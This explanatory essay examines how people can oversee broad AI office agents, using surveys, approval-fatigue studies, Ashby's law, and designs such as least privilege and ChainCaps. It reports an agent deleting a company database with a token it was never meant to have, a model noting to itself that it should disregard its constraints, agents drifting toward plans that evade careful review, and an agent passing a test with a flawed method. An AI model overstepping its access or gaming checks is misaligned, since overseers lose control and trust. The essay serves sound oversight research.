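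All three companies that paid for these surveys sell products that other companies might buy if the results worry them. That is a reason to distrust the headlines, but the true figures aren't necessarily lower. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33% said new agents received just the access their task required. People who are mistaken about their agents' permissions could easily miss an agent that exceeds them.

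### The runs nobody counts

A single well-documented failure can show that a kind of harm is possible, which is useful when people believe it isn't. When Crane reported the deletion, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". But neither the PocketOS case nor the surveys can show how often such failures happen, because nobody publishes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. In one training run, for instance, OpenAI found 27 cases of a model leaving itself notes about disregarding its normal constraints. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent, but outsiders can't check that without the total number of attempts.

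A survey that counts companies has the same problem. If a company's agents carry out N tasks and each task has an independent chance q of going out of scope, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This equals EMA's 65% when N × q is about 1.05. That means one incident in about 950 tasks if each company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks, or one in about 950,000 if they carry out a million. EMA's result fits both rates equally well, although a supervisor would treat agents with these two rates very differently.

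The lack of totals also makes it impossible to compare broad and narrow agents. A company might record 30 incidents with its broad agents and 10 with its narrow ones. If the broad agents handled 300,000 tasks and the narrow ones 50,000, the broad agents had only one incident per 10,000 tasks, half the rate of the narrow ones. Even these rates could mislead if the company gave one group harder work or more dangerous permissions.

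Public cases probably can't fill this gap, because they overrepresent dramatic failures and agents whose users post about them. A deployer could count its own tasks, since the harness starts and ends each one, and record which functions the agent used and whether anything went wrong. Many deployers aren't ready to do this. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents had no automated, central list of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

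## Can people keep up with a broad agent?

A company that can produce a complete record of its agent's actions still needs somebody to read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two U.S. presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Reading it would take about half an hour, so a supervisor would need most of a working day to read the logs of a dozen such tasks.

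The office agent's supervisor will therefore see only a fraction of what the agent does, and will usually have only a few ways to respond. A result from the 1950s is one way to think about how much this matters.

### Three buttons for a thousand situations

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. His law of requisite variety compares the number of states a system can be in with the number of responses available to whoever regulates it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, define the variety V of a system as the logarithm of the number of states that can be told apart. If E is the system, R the regulator and E′ the outcome after regulation, the law is:

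V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

The variety left in the outcome is at least the system's variety, V(E), minus the regulator's variety, V(R). Complete control means getting the same outcome whatever happens, and it requires V(R) to be at least as large as V(E).

Suppose the office agent can present its supervisor with 1,024 different situations, and the supervisor can approve, refuse or ask a question. With logarithms to base 2, variety comes out in bits:

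- V(E) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits
- V(R) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits
- V(E′) ≥ 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 bits

A variety of 8.4 bits corresponds to about 340 different outcomes, or 1,024 divided by three.

Extra functions add little variety if they stay separate, but a great deal if they interact. A function with 128 situations has a variety of 7 bits. Eight such functions have 1,024 situations between them, so a supervisor who can take them one at a time faces 10 bits. If the danger depends on the state of all eight at once, the supervisor faces 128⁸ combinations, or 56 bits.

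However, the formula holds only if the same response leads to a different outcome in each situation, and many responses don't work like that. "Stop everything" turns all 1,024 situations into one outcome, in which the agent does nothing more. A supervisor with only this response has a variety of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so by the formula at least 10 bits of variety should remain in the outcomes, but none do.

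Stopping everything also stops the useful work, and it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. A supervisor who wants the invoices paid needs more selective responses. Some of these, such as refusing every payment to a new bank account, also deal with many situations at once.

The formula also counts differences that nobody cares about. Paying the printing firm at 2:00 and paying it at 2:05 count as two outcomes, even though both are fine. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) states the law in terms of keeping an essential variable within range, which is closer to what a supervisor wants. If 1,000 of the 1,024 situations are harmless when approved, the supervisor needs only two responses, approving those and refusing the other 24, but it is hard to recognise which 24 to refuse.

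Ashby's law therefore doesn't prove that people can't oversee a broad agent. Janssen draws a more modest conclusion from it, that an occasional audit can't be the only check on agents that keep choosing new paths, and calls this an application of the law rather than a proof.

### Being able to step in, and doing so in time

A list of available responses doesn't show whether anyone will use them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) extend requisite variety to cover how often a controller can intervene, how quickly it reacts and whether its decisions use the power it has. The founder of PocketOS had the authority to stop the agent that deleted his database, but the deletion took nine seconds. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

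The gap can be large even when no single step goes badly. If a supervisor looks at 80% of harmful requests in time, recognises half of those as harmful, and acts on 90% of the ones they recognise, the chance of preventing the harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%, even if the button works every time.

### Approving by habit

We have the best data on the middle number in that sum, the chance of recognising a harmful request. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, also makes people less likely to recognise a harmful request. So does anchoring, because the prompt shows users the agent's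 choice before they have formed their own view.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't establish that they are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9%. Measuring attention requires planting dangerous requests and counting how many users refuse.

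Anthropic tested whether people would catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

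Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers also had no code or customers of their own to lose, and engineers guarding their own company's data might well do better. But people who did three times as well would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. The study also covered only one function, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a supervisor whose prompts alternate between bank transfers, contracts and code. Changing subjects might keep that person more alert, or they might understand fewer of the requests.

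People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The office agent's supervisor might give more thought to one plan for next month's engineer visits than to fifteen separate bookings. Reviewing the plan wouldn't help with an error like the wrong address, because a plan built on that error would still look sensible.

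Many users remove the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. An earlier Anthropic study is more encouraging about experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. People do this more as they gain experience, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring, which may be a better use of their time, though the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

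### When the work outgrows its reviewers

Answering a prompt takes a person seconds, but reviewing finished work can take an hour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines such reviews at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

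Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviews changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
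| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who read everything would have had roughly three and a half times as many lines to read. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and some changes need no comment. The company also chose to let software approve some pull requests near the end of the period, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate.

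The code did not visibly get worse either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is a serious point for lighter supervision. He and colleagues treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The share of undone changes also leaves out faults that no engineer has noticed. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may find the change harder to absorb.

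Elsewhere, people still review code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive AI users account for most of it.

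### How many agents can one person watch?

Those very productive users often run several agents at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing agents is a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing ordinary programs was a problem of giving commands. Robotics researchers have worked on the attention problem for much longer.

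*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts Olsen and Wood's early rule that the best number of robots for one person is roughly the time each robot can work alone divided by the time it then needs from the person. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found some tasks with no such limit.

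By this rule, a person could supervise five agents that each work alone for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of attention. If the agents do different kinds of work, and the supervisor needs another 4 minutes each time to recall the relevant contract or code, the number falls to 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. Better agents can work alone for longer, which raises the number again. But the rule assumes that the supervisor knows which agent needs attention, and an agent that is paying the wrong supplier may show no sign of trouble.

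Swamy, Reddy and Levine (2019) write in *Scaled Autonomy* that as the number of robots grows, people lose the ability to tell which one needs them most. They recorded which robot a user chose to help when there were only a few, trained a model on those choices, and let the model choose when there were many. In a study with twelve participants, this helped people with a simulated navigation task. But all the robots had the same job, so one user's choices could teach the model what urgent trouble looks like. An office supervisor would have to compare problems as different as a late payment and a faulty code release, and might not choose well even with only two to choose between.

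The experiment closest to present-day agents is *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tested a tool for coordinating and monitoring several coding agents. Participants, most of whom had little experience of working this way, ran an average of 3.25 agents at once with the tool, about one more than without it. They also finished more of their assigned tasks and worked faster. Their average rating of how much control they felt rose from 3.94 to 4.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A better interface helps, but three or four agents doing one kind of work are still much less to oversee than a dozen tasks across eight functions.

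### One fruit fly in place of many

Even with plenty of time, a supervisor needs to be able to recognize a mistake. Passi and Singh observed this problem in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents perform routine scientific tasks.

In one task, an agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Anyone who checked only the result would have approved a method that could easily fail on the next set of flies.

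Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could check this quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

The check takes seconds, but only for somebody who knows how flies walk. It also misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the plot looks normal.

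The team also disagreed about how detailed the agent's prompt should be. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, but it did slightly worse in a small trial. A detailed prompt cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Similarly, a manager who writes out every consideration for a disputed invoice has already done most of the work.

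These scientists were testing agents and reviewed the runs afterwards rather than supervising them live. Passi and Singh also describe only a few cases, so the fieldwork can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. Still, specialists who had designed the task themselves and knew the right answer had to go through the steps to find the mistake.

Ryo's knowledge of flies wouldn't help him judge a supplier contract. A company could assign a specialist to each of the office agent's eight functions, which would provide the expertise, but the specialists could miss errors that involve more than one function. With the wrong address, for instance, the purchasing and payments specialists would each see documents that agree, and neither would discover the error. A generalist can more easily see how the functions connect but can't judge each of them in depth. A company with a broad agent probably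 needs both kinds of supervisor, which reduces the savings from having one agent.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared to take over when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way with AI agents.

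They argue that users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each request as an expert would, using information that arrives faster than they can read it. Under this load, people fall back on rules of thumb. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting mistakes.

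Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then check them even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval counts as success but no longer depends on careful checking.

The argument combines a decline in attention within a session with a lasting loss of skill over months of supervising agents. The first does seem to happen, as in Anthropic's experiment, but the second is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss with other AI tools, developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were writing with help rather than supervising an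 agent. A direct test would measure how well supervisors catch planted errors at the start and a year later, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, but an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first part of the reply is convincing, but the second is speculative. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may already be adapting.

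Better tools can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues propose several, but users rarely study explanations closely, and a fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. An interface also can't make a tired person less tired or give a bookkeeper a knowledge of programming.

The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that existing laws require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences can produce this alignment, since people tend to prefer confident, agreeable answers. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its rare mistakes catch people off guard. An agent that seldom fails may still do less harm, even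 if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures. If it makes 10 serious errors a year and the supervisor catches 20%, 8 get through, compared with 50 for an agent that makes 100 errors under a supervisor who catches half.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person than alone. In such systems, the person often contributes knowledge the agent lacks, such as what the user wants. People who do this well may still miss one bad action when they have to sit through hundreds of correct ones.

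Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are organisational. Companies can rotate supervisors, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from. They can also plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. This would give the office manager a detection rate for each function, instead of an approval rate that means very little. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

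### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to override, reverse or disregard its outputs.

Most of these requirements concern what a person is able to do, but an overseer who is able to refuse every dangerous command may still refuse only one in twenty. Passi and Singh warn that an organisation can name somebody nearby as the person in charge. That person then takes the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing, a position researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

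The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Papers written before the change often give August 2, 2026 as the start date.

Even after those dates, Article 14 may not cover the office agent. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They argue that the Act treats a system as having clear limits when it goes into use, a fairly stable level of risk, and responsibilities clearly divided among the companies involved.

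A broad agent fits this scheme badly because its uses depend on what people ask it to do. A vendor might sell the office agent for mail, scheduling and purchasing, none of which is on the list. If a manager then asks it to pick the five best job applications in the mailbox, it is being used for recruitment, which is on the list. Its tools and permissions have not changed, and nobody has bought or installed anything that would prompt them to reconsider its legal status. A narrow recruitment tool would have been easy to classify from the start.

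A company that does fall under Article 14 will also need evidence that its oversight was real. Janssen points out that a plain log of actions can't establish whether a human was able to intervene, because it records what the agent did but not who had the authority to stop it or how long they had. For a payment, the log would need to record who could have refused it, when the request reached that person and when the money left. Janssen's argument rests on logic, and he has designed an experiment with expert panels to test it but reports no results yet.

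## Would narrower agents or tighter limits make oversight easier?

When supervisors can't keep up with a broad agent, a company can hire more supervisors or give them less to supervise. It could replace the office agent with eight narrow agents, one for each function, or keep the single agent and limit what it can combine.

### Services instead of a general agent

The argument for narrow systems is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a particular kind of task. One of his examples is a system that could translate better than any human but do nothing else. Together, the services could do everything people want from a general agent, and some would develop new services.

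Services appeal to a supervisor because each has a bounded task. A company can test the scheduling service for double bookings without also testing payments, and can replace it without changing the other seven. Drexler points out that software engineers ordinarily work this way, and that services can compete with and check one another. He also argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world while its task stays limited, so all eight office agents could run on the same general model.

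Drexler accepts that these measures reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but do not solve it. He also says that further study is needed of the conditions that would keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. He is writing about superintelligence and offers arguments but no measurements.

### What a company gives up by splitting

According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the main technical advantage of a single agent is its one continuous memory, which lets every step of its reasoning use everything that came before. Several agents have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of the detail.

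The single record helps the supervisor too. If the office agent pays a disputed invoice, one trajectory shows, in order, everything it read and did for that task. With separate agents for mail, files and payments, an investigator has to match up three trajectories and the messages between them.

A broad agent is probably also cheaper, because the underlying model can already do all eight jobs, while each new narrow agent needs its own login, tests and supervisor. Drexler expected highly general agents to offer no compelling value over services, but many of the vendors in Staufer and colleagues' index are betting on broad agents.

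### Splitting the work in experiments

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team, giving each the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with tasks ranging from financial analysis to planning in Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns of reasoning per task | Coordination failures |
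|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | Not possible |
| Separate agents, with results joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| A coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |
| A coordinator, with workers that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |

Teams whose members communicated did about as well as one agent on average, but results varied widely by task. A coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than one agent on financial analysis, where separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent, because each step depended on the one before and the extra agents had little useful to do. On WorkBench, a set of common business activities that is closest to the office agent's work, results ranged from 11% worse to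 6% better.

A coordinator with workers succeeded about as often as a single agent but took almost four times as many turns, and a supervisor would have to read them all to follow the work.

The study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones 4.4 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a simple model of how errors add up. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and a single uncaught error spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, p(1 − d) replaces p. With eight agents and an error rate of 2%, the job fails 14.9% of the time without a coordinator and 3.9% of the time with one that catches three-quarters of the errors.

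One agent that did all eight parts with the same error rate would also fail 14.9% of the time. The model therefore supports adding a checker, whether the company has one agent or eight.

The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent in the study already failed more than half the tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success once they controlled for other factors.

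They report that teams of agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, the performance case for splitting work among agents gets weaker as models improve, and the study's best models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 comparisons on two of the benchmarks, but the term that represents it in their statistical model was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks.

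A more basic limitation for oversight is that Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, so they divided the work without dividing the permissions. They also didn't test whether people could supervise a team more easily than a single agent.

### What goes wrong at the handoffs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the results. In one case, a login kept failing because an agent didn't tell its supervising agent what kind of username the service required, and the supervising agent didn't ask.

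A change to one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%, which suggests that some of these failures come from poor organisation rather than weak models. An AI model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with human experts was fairly good (0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the failure rates don't show whether an agent should be split, because a single agent might have failed just as often on the same tasks. *ToMAS* (2026) cites several direct comparisons, which are more informative, and concludes that the simpler system generally performs better when cost and computing power are equal.

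Some handoffs fail because no agent questions what it receives. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Adding critics doesn't always help. In another case in the same paper, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

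Others are ordinary software faults. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned work with several agents. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common, and the most frequent causes were faults in workflow, tool connections and memory. In one report, a manager agent sent structured data to a component that accepted only plain text. The ranking covers only problems that arose when people joined agents together, so it doesn't show whether joining them causes more trouble than it prevents.

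### Does splitting remove the complexity or move it?

Dividing work among narrower agents seems to remove some problems and add others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares teams that share a workspace with teams whose members have private information and act for different people. Some failures, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, disappear when each agent has its own context. Others get worse, and new ones appear that can't occur in a shared workspace.

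Kim and colleagues' error counts show a similar trade-off. Single agents omitted necessary context at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, and adding a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%, which counts against the argument that one agent keeps better track of context. But the coordinated teams also had coordination failures, which a single agent can't have. These were rare with a simple coordinator but reached 12.4% when the workers could also communicate with each other.

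Suppose the company has eight separate agents, and the customer record still contains the old address. The purchasing agent copies it onto the order, and the payment agent finds that the documents match and pays, as before. However, the mail agent can no longer overwrite the correct address in the billing system, because its login doesn't work there. If each agent has its own memory, an outdated note in one can't cause errors in the others either. Splitting the work among agents stops errors from spreading through shared credentials and shared memory, but not through the most common route, in which one function uses what another has produced.

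Eight agents that talk to each other directly have 28 possible links, the same as the number of pairs among the office agent's functions. Sending all messages through a coordinator reduces the links to eight, but the coordinator then receives what every other agent finds. Even without payment or mail tools, it could still combine a bank statement with a calendar entry and draw a conclusion nobody wanted it to share.

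Even when work is split among narrower agents, someone still has to supervise the whole system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checks on the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the joint work is finished. It argues that checking each component can't replace checking the system. In terms of Ashby's law, splitting the work reduces what a supervisor has to handle only if the parts stop affecting each other.

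In the office example, code deployment is probably the best function to separate, because a mistake could be serious and the work rarely needs customer records or invoices. Mail, calendars and customer records are used together all day, so separating them would add many handoffs for less benefit.

### Fewer permissions for each task

A company can keep one broad agent and still get some of the benefits of narrow ones by applying least privilege, an old security principle under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. An administrator can set these permissions once for a payroll program, but a broad agent's tasks keep changing, so its permissions have to change with them.

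To pay the printing firm, the office agent needs to search the mailbox, look up the supplier and make one payment of up to the invoiced amount. The harness could grant those permissions at the start of the task and withdraw them at the end. During the task, the agent would have only three functions, so overseers would have three pairs of functions to consider instead of 28. The agent could still do many different jobs over the course of a day, with only a few permissions at any one time.

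Limits like these fail if the agent can reach other credentials, as happened at PocketOS. Isolation means separating the agent from things it shouldn't be able to reach or be influenced by. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five boundaries where this is needed: with the agent's users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents and the wider environment. The paper classifies each failure by the boundary that failed first. At PocketOS this was arguably the boundary with tools, because the agent found a token nobody had meant to give it. The boundary between the agent's decisions and its actions then failed too, because Railway's API deleted the data immediately.

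Jing and colleagues also warn in their survey that if an agent is split into several, a fault in one can spread to the rest, because agents forward, summarise and store each other's messages. Shared memory makes the fault harder to undo. The researchers suggest that dividing up memory and privileges may protect a system more durably than filtering its prompts.

### Finding the dangerous combinations in advance

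To set sensible limits, someone has to work out which combinations could do harm. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use in aviation to find hazards in the way parts interact. For the office agent's confidential contract, the analysis might go like this:

1. List the people the system affects, including those who never use it. The supplier who signed the contract is one.
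2. Ask what each of them values. The supplier wants its prices to stay confidential.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a competitor learning the prices.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as quoting the contract in an email.
5. Write a requirement that prevents it, then turn the requirement into a rule that software can enforce.

The rules have four levels. Software blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows others without asking, and sends uncertain ones to a person. Required sequences are easy to forget because people think of limits as prohibitions. For example, the calendar agent must notify every attendee after it moves a meeting.

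Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. A program searched all sequences of actions up to a certain length. It quickly found leaks when the agent had no rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They haven't yet built the software that would enforce such rules on a working agent. The calendar agent also has only three tools, and an analyst would have to list far more people and losses for all eight office functions.

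### Data that can lose authority but never gain it

Least privilege alone can't protect the contract if the agent's task is to summarise it and then write to another supplier, because the task requires both permissions. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach the limit to the data instead. Each piece of data has a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines pieces of data x₁ to xₖ into a new piece y, the software works out the new budget:

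B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the widest budget the tool's output may have, and ∩ means keeping only the destinations that appear in every set. A step can remove destinations but can't add any.

Suppose the office manager asks for a summary that compares the contract with published market prices:

- The contract's budget is {show to the manager, save in the legal folder}.
- The published prices have the budget {show to the manager, save in the legal folder, send outside}.
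- The summarising tool passes on all three destinations.
- The summary's budget is what these sets have in common: {show to the manager, save in the legal folder}.

The manager can read the summary. If the agent tries to email it to another supplier, the software blocks the message because "send outside" isn't in the summary's budget. ChainCaps handles the unsafe pair in Spera's proof by letting the agent keep both abilities but not use them on the same data. If the manager wants to send the summary, an authorised exception can cover that one message.

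Once the model has read the contract, the software can't determine which later sentences the contract influenced, so it applies the contract's limits to everything the model writes from then on. The agent couldn't even email a customer about opening hours. A broad agent that reads mail, calendars and customer records in one long session would soon have hardly anywhere left it could send information. Starting a fresh session for each task cut wrongful blocks from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. In practice, a company that uses ChainCaps would have to divide the agent's work into short, separate tasks.

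Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks, running each task three times. In 56 of the tasks, data could end up somewhere it shouldn't, and the other 26 were legitimate. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. Agents using it still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. The checks added a fraction of a millisecond to each tool call.

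These results depend on accurate manifests, the files in which people describe what data each tool provides and where it can send data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests and 90.9% when they were written from a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half the legitimate tasks failed. These percentages match 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have been very small. The gap is still large enough to suggest that writing the manifests takes most of the effort.

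ChainCaps covers only data that visibly passes through it and assumes the manifests are accurate and the tools trustworthy. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the rates measured without protection don't represent ordinary office work. The method controls where data goes but doesn't check whether the data is true. It would have let the wrong address pass from the customer record to the purchase order, because addresses are supposed to go there.

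### What tight limits cost

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much useful work strict limits might prevent. The software it describes, developed at Microsoft, combines the security policies of all the tools an agent requests for a session by keeping the strictest value of each. If the policies conflict, the session doesn't start.

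A test of this approach used 32 tools governed by 16 policies. By default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The software then rejected 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of sets of three. The clearance rule accounted for 91 of the 95 rejected pairs. A looser setting, which drops that rule but still prevents sensitive data from leaving the organisation, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of sets of three.

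The policy for email conflicted with all 15 others under both settings. An office agent under these rules couldn't both read a file from the shared drive and send an email in the same session. The percentages count combinations in one catalogue of tools, so they don't measure what share of real requests would fail. But a rule that blocked every pair joining a private source to an outside channel would remove 21 of the office agent's 28 pairs (75%), including much of what makes the agent useful.

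Schneider and colleagues think overly strict blocks are acceptable because people can correct them but can't undo a leak. They recommend dividing long chains of tools into shorter ones with separate policies, which reintroduces handoffs.

Their work also gives a reason to check more than pairs. Suppose one tool may run only on networks A and B, another only on B and C, and a third only on A and C. Any two of them share a network, but all three can't run on the same one.

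### Relaxing approvals on evidence

Under graduated autonomy, the amount of human approval an agent needs depends on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. A company relaxes the requirement if the agent proves reliable. The framework from Singapore's IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has singled out. For other actions, people can watch the work live or review it later in batches.

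The office agent might move internal meetings without approval, since anyone can move them back. At first, a person would approve every payment. Once the agent had a good record, the company might let it make small payments to known suppliers without approval and check a sample each week. Payments to new bank accounts would always need approval. A company can also make actions easier to reverse, for instance by delaying payments, so that fewer need approval in advance.

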